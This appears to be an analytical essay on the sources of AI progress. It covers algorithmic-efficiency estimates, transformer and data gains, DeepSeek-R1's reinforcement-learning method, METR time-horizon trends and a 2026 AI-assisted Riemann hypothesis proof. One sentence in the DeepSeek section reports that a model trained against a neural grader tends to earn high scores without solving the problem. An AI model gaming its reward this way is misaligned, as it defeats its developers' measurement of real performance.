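Better methods seemed to have arrived steadily. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, estimated how fast by adding time to the scaling law. In their model, a network of size N trained in a later year performs like a larger network from the starting year, and the same goes for its text:

loss = E + A ÷ (N × e^(at))^α + B ÷ (D × e^(bt))^β

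Here t is the number of years since the start, and a and b are the yearly rates of improvement. Fitting this to published models implied that the compute needed for a given loss halved about every eight months. Gundlach and colleagues put the total improvement at 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023, which would take a little under ten years at that rate.

The estimate is uncertain. The study's lead author, Anson Ho, reviews such estimates in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*. The article gives the study's central figure as a threefold gain a year, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 64 times. The method also assumes that all laboratories have equally good software at any given time. Parker Whitfill has argued that this could distort the result, and Ho accepts that true growth might be as much as nine times slower.

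Ho also finds the total hard to reconcile with the quite similar designs of GPT-2 (2019) and DeepSeek-V3 (2024). The models are almost six years apart, so if efficiency improved tenfold each year, Ho's current best guess for all of training, the later model should be about a million times more efficient.

Scale dependence could make a single invention look like continuing algorithmic progress. Byrnes gives a hypothetical case in which everyone switched from LSTMs to transformers in 2018 and then changed only the amount of compute. If the transformer's advantage was ten times larger at the scale of 2025 than at that of 2018, this method would report a further tenfold improvement in algorithms over those seven years, although nobody had invented anything new. One reader replied that the data include models of many sizes after 2018, which should in principle separate the effect of scale from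 that of new algorithms, but that compute and time rise together so closely that the results are very noisy.

### What small experiments found

Gundlach and colleagues tried to account for the 22,000-fold gain by measuring its parts. They began with ablations, replacing one component at a time in a modern 3.6-million-parameter transformer with an older one. They compared how much compute each version needed to reach a loss of 5.3, the lowest that every version reached.

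| Newer component | What it does | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-normalisation | Rescales signals before each step instead of after it | 1.87 |
| AdamW optimiser | Adapts the size of the adjustments separately for each parameter | 1.67 |
| Rotary position encoding | Marks word order by rotating the query and key lists | 1.44 |
| SwiGLU | Changes the response curve of the small networks | 1.17 |
| RMSNorm | Simplifies the rescaling | 1.09 |
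| Cosine schedule | Changes how the adjustments shrink during training | under 1.05 |

These gains do not multiply. If they did, undoing all the changes except the optimiser would have lost a factor of 3.55, but when the team undid them together the loss was only a factor of 1.33. The predicted gain from an LSTM to the modern transformer was a factor of 21.7, but the measured gain was 7.9. The team compares this to putting a Model T engine into a modern car, where it would run worse than in a Model T. Removing parts one by one therefore exaggerates what each contributed.

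The team estimated from other studies that methods it had not tested would add less than another tenfold. So at small scale, all the known methods together gave less than 100-fold, far short of 22,000-fold.

To measure how the gains change with scale, the team trained transformers of 1.6 to 29 million parameters and LSTMs of 1.6 to 11 million on web text. It fitted a power law with a floor of 1.9 to each family. The exponent was 0.093 for the modern transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM. A transformer with most of its parts reverted to their 2017 versions had an exponent of 0.089, so later refinements had hardly changed the exponent. Switching to an older optimiser hardly changed it either.

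The difference between 0.093 and 0.067 looks small, but it compounds. To match a transformer, an LSTM's compute has to grow as the transformer's compute raised to the power 0.093 ÷ 0.067, or about 1.39. Each tenfold increase in the transformer's compute therefore multiplies its lead by

10^(1.39 − 1) ≈ 2.4

The transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM to reach a loss of 5.3, and 29 times less to reach 4.4. Extrapolating to the compute developers used in 2017 gives a factor of about 77, not far from the 60-fold gain that the earlier study attributed to the switch to the transformer. The calculation changed between versions of the paper, so the first two figures also appear as 6.3 and 26.

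Extending the curves to the compute of 2023 and adding the other methods gives a total gain of 3,360-fold. The transformer and the Chinchilla correction account for 88 per cent of this on a logarithmic scale, which is the natural scale because the factors multiply. Together they contribute nearly 1,300-fold, and everything else contributes less than threefold. An earlier calculation gave a total of 6,930-fold, with a similar share from these two advances. Both totals leave part of the 22,000-fold gain unexplained, and the team suggests that data selection, better ways of dividing text into tokens, and many small improvements may account for the rest.

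Because of scale dependence, the rate of algorithmic progress also depends on which algorithm is used as the baseline. The team imagines a series of modern transformers with a mixture of experts, a design that divides part of the network into many sections and uses only a few for each token. The series improves by about 63 per cent a year relative to LSTMs as compute grows, but it has a constant twofold advantage over ordinary transformers and so shows no improvement relative to them. *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, uses the 2025 figures to show what compute contributed. Between 2017 and 2025, the gain over LSTMs was 21,400-fold for developers whose compute kept growing, but only 155-fold for a developer who stayed at 10^18 operations.

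### How far the extrapolation can carry

The largest LSTM runs in the comparison used less than 10^17 operations, but the conclusions extend to about 10^23. Ho, writing for Epoch AI, accepts the main point but calls this "heroically extrapolating out five orders of magnitude". The scaling might change over that range. When the team changed the gap between the two exponents by 25 per cent in either direction, keeping the losses at 10^16 operations as measured, the total gain for 2023 ranged from 485-fold to 35,860-fold, so the exact total is weak evidence. In every variant, though, the transformer and the Chinchilla correction accounted for most of the gain.

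The LSTM side of the comparison rests on one basic single-layer design. The team gave it a fair chance in some respects, tuning the size of the adjustments separately for each design, trying two layers and finding them worse, and dropping an old safeguard against memorisation because the LSTM did better without it. But researchers have studied LSTMs far less at large scale than transformers, whose best settings took years to find, so better settings could narrow the gap. The team also left out newer LSTM variants, which is reasonable for a history of what people had in 2017 but less so for a claim about what LSTMs could ever do.

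Other features of the test probably understate the transformer's lead. The texts were only 128 tokens long, and a transformer's direct links between distant words should matter more in longer texts. Counting operations also leaves out the transformer's fuller use of graphics processors, which made its advantage in training time larger than its advantage in arithmetic.

Commenters on Byrnes's essay objected that the ablations covered about six innovations out of more than forty. One listed the methods in recent Chinese models, including a new optimiser called Muon, which the commenter thought was worth about a factor of two by itself. One of the paper's authors replied that these were out of scope because the estimate they were trying to explain ends in the first half of 2023. Byrnes raised his own guess for improvements to the core learning method since 2018, excluding the transformer itself,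 from 3–5 to about 10.

The paper probably understates its case by counting mixture of experts as a constant gain of at most twofold. Forethought points to two later studies that estimate a 7-fold gain at 10^22 operations and a 20-fold gain at 10^20, growing with compute in both cases. The estimates differ, but if either is roughly right, scale-dependent methods account for even more of the total.

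### Better data

Gundlach and colleagues did not vary the training text, which may matter more than any of the components they did vary. Beren Millidge (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, argues that much of what people call algorithmic progress comes from better data. Developers once trained on barely sorted web pages, but now filter the pages heavily and add text generated by other models.

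Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, took one published recipe for building and training a model and one public text collection for each year from 2019 to 2025. They trained models with combinations of the two, using up to 10^19 operations, and scored them on ten fairly easy question sets, mostly multiple-choice. Switching from the 2019 text to the 2025 text cut the compute needed by a factor of 12.0, and switching from the 2019 recipe to the 2025 recipe cut it by a factor of 3.7.

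Both starting points were already transformers, so the modest gain from recipes fits the finding that little else in the design has mattered since 2017. Changing both at once improved efficiency by 1.57 times a year, or about 15-fold over the six years, so here too the combined gain was smaller than the product of the two separate gains, which is 44.

Patel and Han doubt that their result carries over to the largest models. A small network has little capacity, so it gains a lot from carefully chosen text, whereas a large one may do better with more text of lower average quality. They also think that new recipes helped mainly by making very large training runs possible, because they prevented failures that do not occur in small ones. A comparison at 10^19 operations cannot measure that benefit.

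Progress toward a fixed, modest target has still been fast. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that the training time needed to match GPT-2's loss fell 700-fold between 2019 and 2026. This seems to conflict with the claim that small-scale progress has been slow, though the number of operations may not have fallen by the same factor. Byrnes examines a similar case, in which Andrej Karpathy trained a model to GPT-2's level for $73, about 600 times less than GPT-2 had cost. Byrnes guesses that cheaper hardware contributed a factor of 6, better use of it 2.5, better learning methods 5 and better data 8. He chose these rough guesses to fit the total, but they show how new designs can account for only a small part of a large gain.

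Data is hard to classify as either an idea or an ingredient. A rule for filtering web pages is an idea that someone can write down. Text written by paid experts is an ingredient that companies have to accumulate, and text written by a larger model depends on the compute used to train that model.

### Methods for developers who were scaling

Methods that benefit from more compute may have come to dominate because developers were planning to use more of it. A laboratory that expects to train a model a hundred times larger next year has reason to keep the methods that work at that size and drop the rest. Ho quotes Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, as saying that many ideas "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale". Some methods do work better with less compute. Forethought cites a study claiming that filtering text helps at low compute but eventually does harm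 at high compute. If developers had spent their money on getting the most out of a small, fixed budget, researchers might have found more methods of that kind, and the record would seem to give less support to the computer scientist Rich Sutton's "Bitter Lesson", that general methods which exploit growing compute win in the end.

The evidence that developers selected methods that favour scale is indirect, and the ablations count somewhat against a strong version of this claim. Nearly all the refinements adopted after 2017 gave about the same gain at each scale tested, so developers were willing to keep methods that did not favour scale. Some of these, such as the changes to normalisation, may have survived because they made long training runs more stable, which would be another form of selection for scale.

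Forethought describes a related effect in which more compute makes ideas easier to find. A method with a twofold advantage can be hard to distinguish from a well-tuned older method, but if that advantage grows to a hundredfold at a larger scale, even a crude test will reveal it. In this account, each increase in compute makes new ideas workable or detectable, so much of what looks like inventiveness depends on the compute available for experiments.

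### What language models were waiting for

If a good laboratory had received the transformer paper in 2007, ten years early, it might have built a better translation program a few years sooner, but it could not have built anything like the language models of the 2020s. The compute used in notable training runs has grown about 4.2-fold a year and had reached roughly 10^23 operations by 2024–2025. Extrapolating back gives about 10^15 operations in 2012. At that scale the transformer's lead over the LSTM was about eightfold, and with the compute of 2007 it would presumably have been smaller. The laboratory might even have seen the transformer as one useful technique among several.

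Without the transformer and the Chinchilla correction, developers in 2023 would have needed nearly 1,300 times more compute to reach the same loss. If compute had still grown 4.2 times a year, that would have taken about five more years. The delay could have been longer, since investors might not have paid for such growth if the models had been worse. It could also have been shorter, because Forethought thinks that a badly built transformer in 2026 would still have beaten an LSTM by about a hundredfold, and that somebody would soon have noticed.

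By the same measure, the transformer's estimated 77-fold lead at 2017 levels of compute equalled about three years of growth in compute, much less than the ten years that AI Impacts requires for a substantial discontinuity. Three years is also the lower estimate for AlexNet, but the transformer's lead kept growing for years after the idea was public.

Language models were thus mainly ingredient-limited. The most important idea they needed was the transformer, which in 2017 improved them about as much as a few years of growth in compute would have. Most of the transformer's eventual benefit came from the compute that companies later used to train it.

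## Reasoning models and reinforcement learning, 2022–2026

Until 2024, companies improved language models mainly by training larger ones on more and better text. In September 2024, OpenAI released o1, a model trained partly by trial and error that writes out long reasoning before it answers. It solved 74 per cent of the problems on a difficult mathematics exam for American high-school students, compared with about 9 per cent for OpenAI's earlier model GPT-4o. Missing ingredients may explain the timing of this jump better than a single missing idea, because researchers had published the main parts of the method by 2022, and it works less well on weaker models.

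### How the training works

OpenAI did not publish its training method, but four months later the Chinese company DeepSeek published its own in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). This method uses reinforcement learning, in which a program tries something, receives a score called a reward, and changes so that behaviour that earns high rewards becomes more likely.

DeepSeek started from a base model, a network that has learned only to predict text. For each question the model wrote 16 solutions, which differed because tokens are chosen partly at random. A simple checker compared the final answer with the known one or, for programming problems, ran the code on test cases. The model earned a reward for a correct answer and for putting its reasoning and answer in the required format, but not for the quality of the reasoning.

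The update rule, known as GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), compares each attempt with the others on the same question:

advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group

Suppose 4 of the 16 attempts are correct, and ignore the reward for format. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each correct attempt has an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training then adjusts the model's parameters to increase

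average of (new probability of the attempt ÷ old probability × advantage) − penalty

This makes the correct attempts more likely and the wrong ones less likely. The penalty grows as the model drifts from a recent copy of itself, and a limit on the ratio of probabilities stops a single update from changing the model too much.

If all 16 attempts fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that question. The chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)^16, where p is the chance that a single attempt succeeds. That is 81 per cent when p is 0.1, 15 per cent when p is 0.01, and under 2 per cent when p is 0.001. The method therefore works only if the model can already solve some of the questions some of the time.

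DeepSeek ran 10,400 training updates with 32 questions each, for a total of about 5.3 million attempts. As training went on, the model, R1-Zero, wrote increasingly long solutions and began to check its work and try alternatives, although nobody had given it examples of this. At one point the word "wait" suddenly became much more common in its reasoning. Late in training, DeepSeek doubled the maximum solution length, and the model's score and the length of its solutions both jumped. R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese, so DeepSeek trained the final model, R1, in several further stages that included written examples.

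### The parts that existed by 2022

In 2022 researchers found that language models solved more problems when the prompt contained worked examples, or just the words "Let's think step by step". This technique, called chain-of-thought prompting, requires no change to the model.

The same year, Eric Zelikman and colleagues published STaR ("self-taught reasoner"), a way to train on such reasoning. Their model wrote out reasoning for questions with known answers. They kept the reasoning that led to the right answer, trained the model on it and repeated the process. When the model failed, they gave it the answer and had it write reasoning that led there. STaR already had the attempts, the checker and the update. The main difference is that GRPO also learns from failed attempts, by making them less likely.

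By 2022 OpenAI was already using reinforcement learning to make language models more helpful, with a second network that predicted which answers people would prefer. On the day o1 appeared, Jason Rute wrote in an online discussion, *OpenAI "Learning to Reason with LLMs"* (van Doorn, Topaz and Rute, 2024), that its approach resembled ones that already worked for proving theorems by computer.

People did not know that such a plain version would work at a large scale, and part of the insight was to leave things out. According to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), DeepSeek's original report recorded two early attempts that failed. One graded each step of the reasoning with a second network, and the other searched a tree of partial solutions. DeepSeek also avoided using a network to grade final answers in mathematics, because the model being trained tends to find ways to get a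 high score from such a grader without solving the problem.

### The scores

OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) compares o1 with GPT-4o on several tests, using one attempt per question for the three scored in per cent:

| Test | GPT-4o | o1-preview | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 44.6% | 74.4% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 50.6% | 73.3% | 77.3% |
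| MMLU (knowledge of many subjects) | 88.0% | 92.3% | 90.8% |
| Codeforces (programming contests, percentile among people) | 11 | 62 | 89 |

The gain was large in mathematics and programming and small in general knowledge. People did not prefer o1-preview's answers on some writing tasks, and ARC Prize found only modest scores on its ARC-AGI puzzles. More computing at the time of use also helped. o1 solved 93 per cent of AIME problems when it made 1,000 attempts at each and a scoring program chose among them.

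These figures are not a clean before-and-after comparison, because OpenAI did not say that it built o1 from GPT-4o. DeepSeek's results allow a cleaner one. Its base model solved 15.6 per cent of the same AIME problems, and R1-Zero, which DeepSeek trained from that model with reinforcement learning, solved 77.9 per cent. Some of that gain may have come from learning to format answers as required, which a base model is not trained to do.

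### How close the rivals were

DeepSeek matched o1's AIME score within four months. Google had released an experimental reasoning model in December 2024, and Moonshot, another Chinese company, published one trained with a similar method in the same month as R1. If o1 had depended on an idea that only OpenAI had, rivals who had to guess how it was trained should have needed longer.

DeepSeek had published GRPO in February 2024, seven months before o1 appeared. Its base model also used a publicly known design. *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) traces the mixture-of-experts approach to a Google translation system from 2020 and says DeepSeek-V3 was not an "out-of-the-blue breakthrough".

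But the results were not fully independent. OpenAI had announced that reinforcement learning on chains of thought worked and published graphs of o1's score rising smoothly with more training and more time to reason, so rivals knew where to spend their money. DeepSeek also found many answers written by OpenAI's models among the web pages it had trained on. Its base model may have picked up some of those models' behavior, though DeepSeek says it did not include those answers on purpose.

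With those reservations, the case looks like a multiple discovery. Several groups succeeded within a few months of each other, two years after the first papers. The most likely change they had in common was the base model.

### The same recipe on smaller models

DeepSeek tried large-scale reinforcement learning on a smaller base model, Qwen2.5-32B. It also trained the same model on R1's written solutions, a method called distillation. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a survey of attempts to reproduce the work, lists these results beside those of other groups:

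| Base model | Parameters (billions) | AIME 2024, reinforcement learning alone | AIME 2024, trained on R1's solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3-Base | 671 | 77.9% | |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 32 | 47.0% | 72.6% |
| MiMo-7B | 7 | 56.4% | |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 7 | 43.3% | 55.5% |

The first figure comes from DeepSeek's paper; the survey has 71.0 per cent. By either figure, the recipe worked on the smaller models, but much less well. Factors other than size also mattered, because MiMo-7B, from the phone maker Xiaomi, beat a model more than four times its size. Xiaomi had built it for reasoning from the start and trained it on text rich in worked problems.

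The last column complicates the ingredient-limited reading. The 32-billion-parameter model was large enough to reason almost as well as R1-Zero after DeepSeek trained it on about 800,000 of R1's solutions, but it could not find such solutions by trial and error alone. A large model's discovery could therefore be passed on to small ones as written solutions.

Further trial and error on the smallest models added little. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) retested several projects that had applied reinforcement learning to a distilled model of 1.5 billion parameters. One had reported gains of 10–15 per cent, but the retest found no significant improvement. Only one project clearly improved the model on every test.

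The groups had different questions and computing power, but they all used base models from 2024 or 2025. Their experiments therefore don't show directly what the recipe would have done for a large model from 2020, which was trained on less text, chosen less carefully. DeepSeek attributes part of its success to the large amount of mathematics and code in V3's training data, which let the base model produce plausible solutions for reinforcement learning to select from.

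The recipe in DeepSeek's paper would have been useless to a good laboratory in 2014, which would have had no transformer and no model able to solve a competition problem even once in a thousand tries. In early 2022 it would have helped somewhat, as STaR did. GPT-4, which DeepSeek designed V3 to rival, came out in March 2023. A laboratory with GPT-4's base model and the recipe could probably have built a reasoning model by the end of that year. Reasoning models were therefore ingredient-limited until about 2023 and insight-limited for at most eighteen months after that, part of which OpenAI must have spent building o1.

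### How much compute it used

Reinforcement learning took little computation at first. Even if each of R1-Zero's 5.3 million attempts had run to the maximum length, the model would have written about 210 billion tokens, or 1.4 per cent of the 14.8 trillion in V3's training text. Writing a token and then training on it takes about a third more computation than training alone. So the reinforcement learning took at most about 2 per cent as much computation as the original training, and probably much less, since few attempts would have reached the limit.

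Reinforcement learning at first used little compute compared with pretraining, so companies could increase it very quickly. OpenAI reported using about ten times more training compute for o3, released in April 2025, than for o1. In July 2025 xAI announced that it had run reinforcement learning for Grok 4 on the scale of its pretraining. Raising reinforcement learning from 2 per cent of pretraining compute to parity takes fifty times more compute for reinforcement learning, but only about doubles the total. This was a kind of overhang, since the chips already existed and the new method gave companies a reason to reassign them. They can do this only once, and after that compute for reinforcement learning can grow no faster than the total budget.

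*DeepSeek-R1* lists hard questions and a reliable checker as ingredients alongside compute. These two are harder to buy than compute, but mathematics and programming contests supply both. DeepSeek did little reinforcement learning on larger software projects because testing each attempt took too long, and R1 was not much better than V3 at that kind of work.

### Whether the trend broke

A school exam stops being informative once models solve nearly all of it. METR, an independent organisation that tests AI models, built a measure without a fixed top score, which Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) describe in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. They collected 170 tasks, mostly in software, which ranged from picking a shell script out of four files to a day or more of engineering. Skilled people attempted most of the tasks, and the typical time of those who succeeded became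 the length of the task. Each AI model then tried every task about eight times. METR fits a curve to the results:

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^β)

Here t is the length of the task, β is how steeply the success rate falls as tasks get longer, and h is the model's time horizon, the length at which it succeeds half the time. OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of about 110 minutes. With β at 0.86, which roughly fits the paper's figures, o3 would succeed on 80 per cent of 22-minute tasks but only 20 per cent of nine-hour ones. The horizon measures difficulty by how long tasks take humans, and the AI usually takes several times less.

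GPT-2, from 2019, had a horizon of 2 seconds. Growth since then has been close to exponential, but estimates of the pace depend on the period and the set of tasks. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) repeated the analysis with 228 tasks:

| Estimate | Period | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kwa and colleagues | 2019 to early 2025 | 207 days | 3.4-fold |
| Time Horizon 1.1 | 2019–2025 | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
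| Time Horizon 1.1 | since 2023 | 131 days | 6.9-fold |
| Time Horizon 1.1 | since 2024 | 89 days | 17-fold |

Progress sped up at about the time reasoning models arrived, and the kinds of mistakes models made also changed. Kwa and colleagues read 31 failed attempts by a GPT-4 model and 32 by o1. The GPT-4 model kept repeating an unsuccessful action in 12 of its attempts, while o1 did so in only 2 but more often gave up too early.

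The trend bent more than it jumped. Claude Opus 4.6 came out two and a half months after Opus 4.5, and Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, puts their horizons at about 12 and 5 hours. At the long-run pace, that puts the newer model about half a year ahead:

log₂(12 ÷ 5) × 196 − 76 ≈ 170 days

Opus 4.6 was about 15 months ahead of the long-run pace, measured from GPT-4 in March 2023, which had a horizon of 3.5 minutes. The 95 per cent interval for Opus 4.6's horizon is 5.3 to 66 hours, so its lead could be anywhere from about 7 months to two and a half years. Even a lead of two and a half years would be far short of a substantial discontinuity.

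Ryan Greenblatt had thought that scaling up reinforcement learning might bring an 8-hour time horizon by August 2025. GPT-5, released that month, had a time horizon of about two hours on METR's first set of tasks. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), Greenblatt concluded that progress was perhaps 50 per cent faster than before, with no very large jumps despite much more reinforcement learning.

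Some of the speed-up may come from how time horizons are measured. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the 228 tasks and found that those taking people 2 minutes were almost as hard for AI as those taking 30. A model can therefore raise its horizon from 3 minutes to 30 with much less improvement than it needs to get from 30 minutes to 5 hours. The best models passed through that lower range between 2023 and early 2025. But growth stayed fast afterwards. The horizon rose from 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 to 320 minutes for Opus 4.5 that November, doubling about every 113 days.

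The growth rate of time horizons is more certain than any single measurement. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, allowed for errors in the human times and found that the doubling time never moved by more than 10 per cent, though individual horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The data are weakest for the longest tasks, because people had been timed on only 5 of the 31 that take eight hours or more. A mistake that METR (2026) corrected in March had inflated recent horizons by up to a quarter. By May, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable, so the original tasks can no longer show whether the growth rate is still changing.

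Critics also doubt that the horizons describe real work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares them with internal data from OpenAI and Google. For the same models and an 80 per cent success rate, horizons estimated from benchmarks are 33 times longer than OpenAI's figure and 41 times longer than Google's. Part of the gap may arise because METR's horizons are in something close to contractor time, and METR found that outside contractors took 5 to 18 times longer than its own maintainers to fix problems in its code. It is harder to explain Naam's other finding that way: OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than the forecasts implied.

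METR's update of November 2026 added much longer and more open-ended tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, conclude that the abilities useful for AI research are growing fast and have become harder to measure. METR separately estimated that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models were weaker on tasks where success is a matter of judgement. When asked to design new tests of AI for METR's researchers, the models produced none that the staff considered useful. Reinforcement learning is hardest to apply to this kind of work because no checker can quickly tell a good attempt from a bad one.

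## The 2026 proof of the Riemann hypothesis

A computer can verify every step of a proof written in a suitable language, so mathematics has the quick checker that judgement-based research lacks. It also had a famous problem that seemed to need a new idea. Bernhard Riemann stated his hypothesis about prime numbers in 1859, and nobody proved it for more than 160 years. In March 2026 the mathematician Terence Tao told an interviewer that people prized the problem partly because they expected a proof to need either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between separate areas. Williams (2026) recalls this remark in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, which reports that eight months later Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, proved the hypothesis with the company's model, Claude.

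### Primes and zeros

Prime numbers (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and so on) follow no obvious pattern, but they thin out at a predictable rate. Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, explains the hypothesis by imagining that each whole number x above 1 has a 1 ÷ ln(x) chance of being prime. Adding these chances for all numbers up to n gives an expected count of primes. The hypothesis is that the true count always differs from the expected count by at most about √n, multiplied by a factor that grows very slowly.

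Up to one million, for example, the chances add up to about 78,627, and there are 78,498 primes. The difference, 129, is less than √n, which is 1,000. No number of such examples can prove the hypothesis for every n. Mathematicians assumed it anyway and proved hundreds of results that depend on it (Yates, 2026, *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*).

Mathematicians usually state the hypothesis in terms of the zeta function:

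ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + 1/4^s + …

Here s is a complex number, which has a real part and an imaginary part. The sum is finite only when the real part is above 1, but the function can be extended to other values of s in a standard way. The extended function equals zero at the negative even numbers, which don't matter here, and at infinitely many other points whose real parts lie between 0 and 1. The hypothesis is that all these other zeros have a real part of exactly 1/2, which puts them on a vertical line called the critical line.

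Each zero adds a wave to the difference between the expected and the true count of primes. If the zero has real part β, its wave grows like n^β. Zeros off the line come in pairs, one on each side, so any zero off the line would bring a wave that grows faster than √n.

### August to November 2026

A partial result can show that many of the zeros lie on the critical line or that none lies far from it. AI proved results of both kinds in 2026, before the full proof appeared.

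In August, Anthropic reported a proof that at least 67.2 per cent of the zeros lie on the critical line. The previous record was 41.6 per cent. Jarred Sumner, an employee who is not a mathematician, had asked an unreleased version of Claude to "take a real stab" at the hypothesis. Claude tried 650 ideas, and none worked. Sumner asked it to try again, and it spent a day and a half directing about 60 subagents, other instances of Claude that ran thousands of numerical checks and reviewed one another's arguments. Claude had the proof after 31 million tokens of output. Sumner contributed little except encouragement.

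In 1973 Hugh Montgomery developed ways to study how the zeros are spaced, but they worked only if the hypothesis was true. Several mathematicians had recently removed that condition, and Claude combined their results with a 2000 paper by Enrico Bombieri. The proof uses a formula that assigns a number to each function in a certain space. Zeros on the line give directions in the space where this number is positive, and zeros off the line give directions where it is negative. An inequality then bounds how many such directions there are, using averages that mathematicians can calculate from the primes. Anthropic identifies Claude's decision to treat the positive and negative directions together as the step that made the result possible.

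James Maynard of the University of Oxford told Scientific American for *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* that the problem of what share of zeros lie on the critical line had been "in need of a new real idea", which Claude's result seemed to provide. He saw no way to get from there to the full hypothesis, because even a share of 100 per cent would allow infinitely many exceptions. Similarly, there are infinitely many square numbers, but their share of all whole numbers shrinks towards zero.

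The share of zeros has a history, so we can measure the jump. Norman Levinson proved in 1974 that at least a third of the zeros lie on the line, and the record reached 41.6 per cent in 2020. That is about 0.18 percentage points a year, which gives a discontinuity of

(67.2 − 41.6) ÷ 0.18 − 6 ≈ 136 years

Brian Conrey had already proved in 1989 that at least two fifths of the zeros lie on the critical line, and progress since then has been slower. At that slower pace, the discontinuity would be nearly 500 years. Both estimates of the discontinuity count as large by AI Impacts' standard, but they rest on a handful of records, and the proportion of zeros proved to lie on the line could reach 100% without settling the hypothesis.

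On 6 October OpenAI published hundreds of results by an unreleased model. One was a proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, which limits how far the zeros can be from the critical line. Aaronson gives the limit as 3/8, so the zeros' real parts lie between 1/8 and 7/8. Before that, nobody could rule out zeros with real parts arbitrarily close to 1. There are about 1.8 × 10²² primes below 10²⁴. The full hypothesis limits the error in the expected count to about 10¹², and the October result limits it to about 10²¹, ignoring slowly growing factors.

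Most consequences of the full Riemann hypothesis also follow from the weaker quasi-Riemann hypothesis, Maksym Radziwiłł of New York University told Quanta Magazine in *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026). The proof needed no new concepts, although mathematicians had expected that it would. Alexander Dunn of Georgia Tech, who with Radziwiłł had pioneered some of the techniques behind it, called it a surprising synthesis of well-known ideas.

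OpenAI's release also contained a determinant argument in the style of the mathematician Sergei Stepanov. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Alpöge's timeline of his own proof starts with it and ends 41 days later, on 16 November. On 20 November Alpöge published a four-page note and about 17 million lines of code in Lean, a programming language for mathematical proofs. A small program called the kernel checks each step of a Lean proof against fixed logical rules, regardless of how people or machines found the proof.

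Dozens of people compiled the proof's Lean code within a day. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certifies that the code proves the hypothesis exactly as it was already stated in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics. Several independently written checkers accepted the proof. The proof also covers the corresponding hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions, which govern primes in sequences such as 3, 7, 11, 15, 19.

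A theorem is either proved or not, so the full hypothesis had no trend from which to calculate a discontinuity, and the nearest substitute is what people expected. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the predicted date was near 2035 just before the announcement, and in July it had been in the 2040s. Mowshowitz thinks the true expectation was somewhat earlier, because many users seldom update their forecasts. Tao had recently guessed 2050 for a proof with AI's help. According to Williams, superforecasters (people with strong records in forecasting contests) had given a 10 per cent chance that another Millennium problem would be solved by the end of the year. The Millennium problems are seven famous questions, including the Riemann hypothesis, that each carry a million-dollar prize.

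### Who had which idea

The main evidence on who contributed what is Alpöge's own note, which Mowshowitz quotes at length. Alpöge describes the argument as a descendant of Stepanov's method, which proves a simpler counterpart of the hypothesis for curves over finite fields. A finite field is a number system with finitely many elements, such as the remainders after division by a prime, and the counterpart limits how many solutions an equation can have there. Stepanov built a polynomial that equals zero at every solution many times over. A polynomial of degree d has at most d zeros, counting repeats. If it has a zero repeated m times at each of N solutions, then

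N × m ≤ d, so N ≤ d ÷ m

A polynomial of degree 1,100 with a tenfold zero at each solution, for example, leaves room for at most 110 solutions.

Mathematicians detect repeated zeros of polynomials by taking derivatives. Whole numbers have no derivatives, so Stepanov's method had no obvious counterpart for ordinary primes. Alpöge and Claude used a chain of theta lifts instead. A theta lift turns one highly symmetrical function into another with a different group of symmetries, and each lift in the chain does a job like that of one repetition of a zero. Alpöge's note assigns the steps roughly as follows:

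| Step | Who supplied it |
|---|---|
| Trying to combine two quite different ideas from a simplified version of the problem | Alpöge |
| Finding the full-scale setting that corresponds to the simplified one | Alpöge |
| Trying chains of theta lifts | Both |
| Making the chain √X lifts long, for a sum over primes up to X | Claude |
| Tens of comparable steps near the end | Claude |
| Writing the proof in Lean | Both |

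For primes up to one million, the chain would have about a thousand lifts. Alpöge expected this suggestion from Claude to astonish other mathematicians. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier 2026) also credits Claude with the idea of the chain, but in the passage Mowshowitz quotes, Alpöge writes that the earlier ideas "led us" to it.

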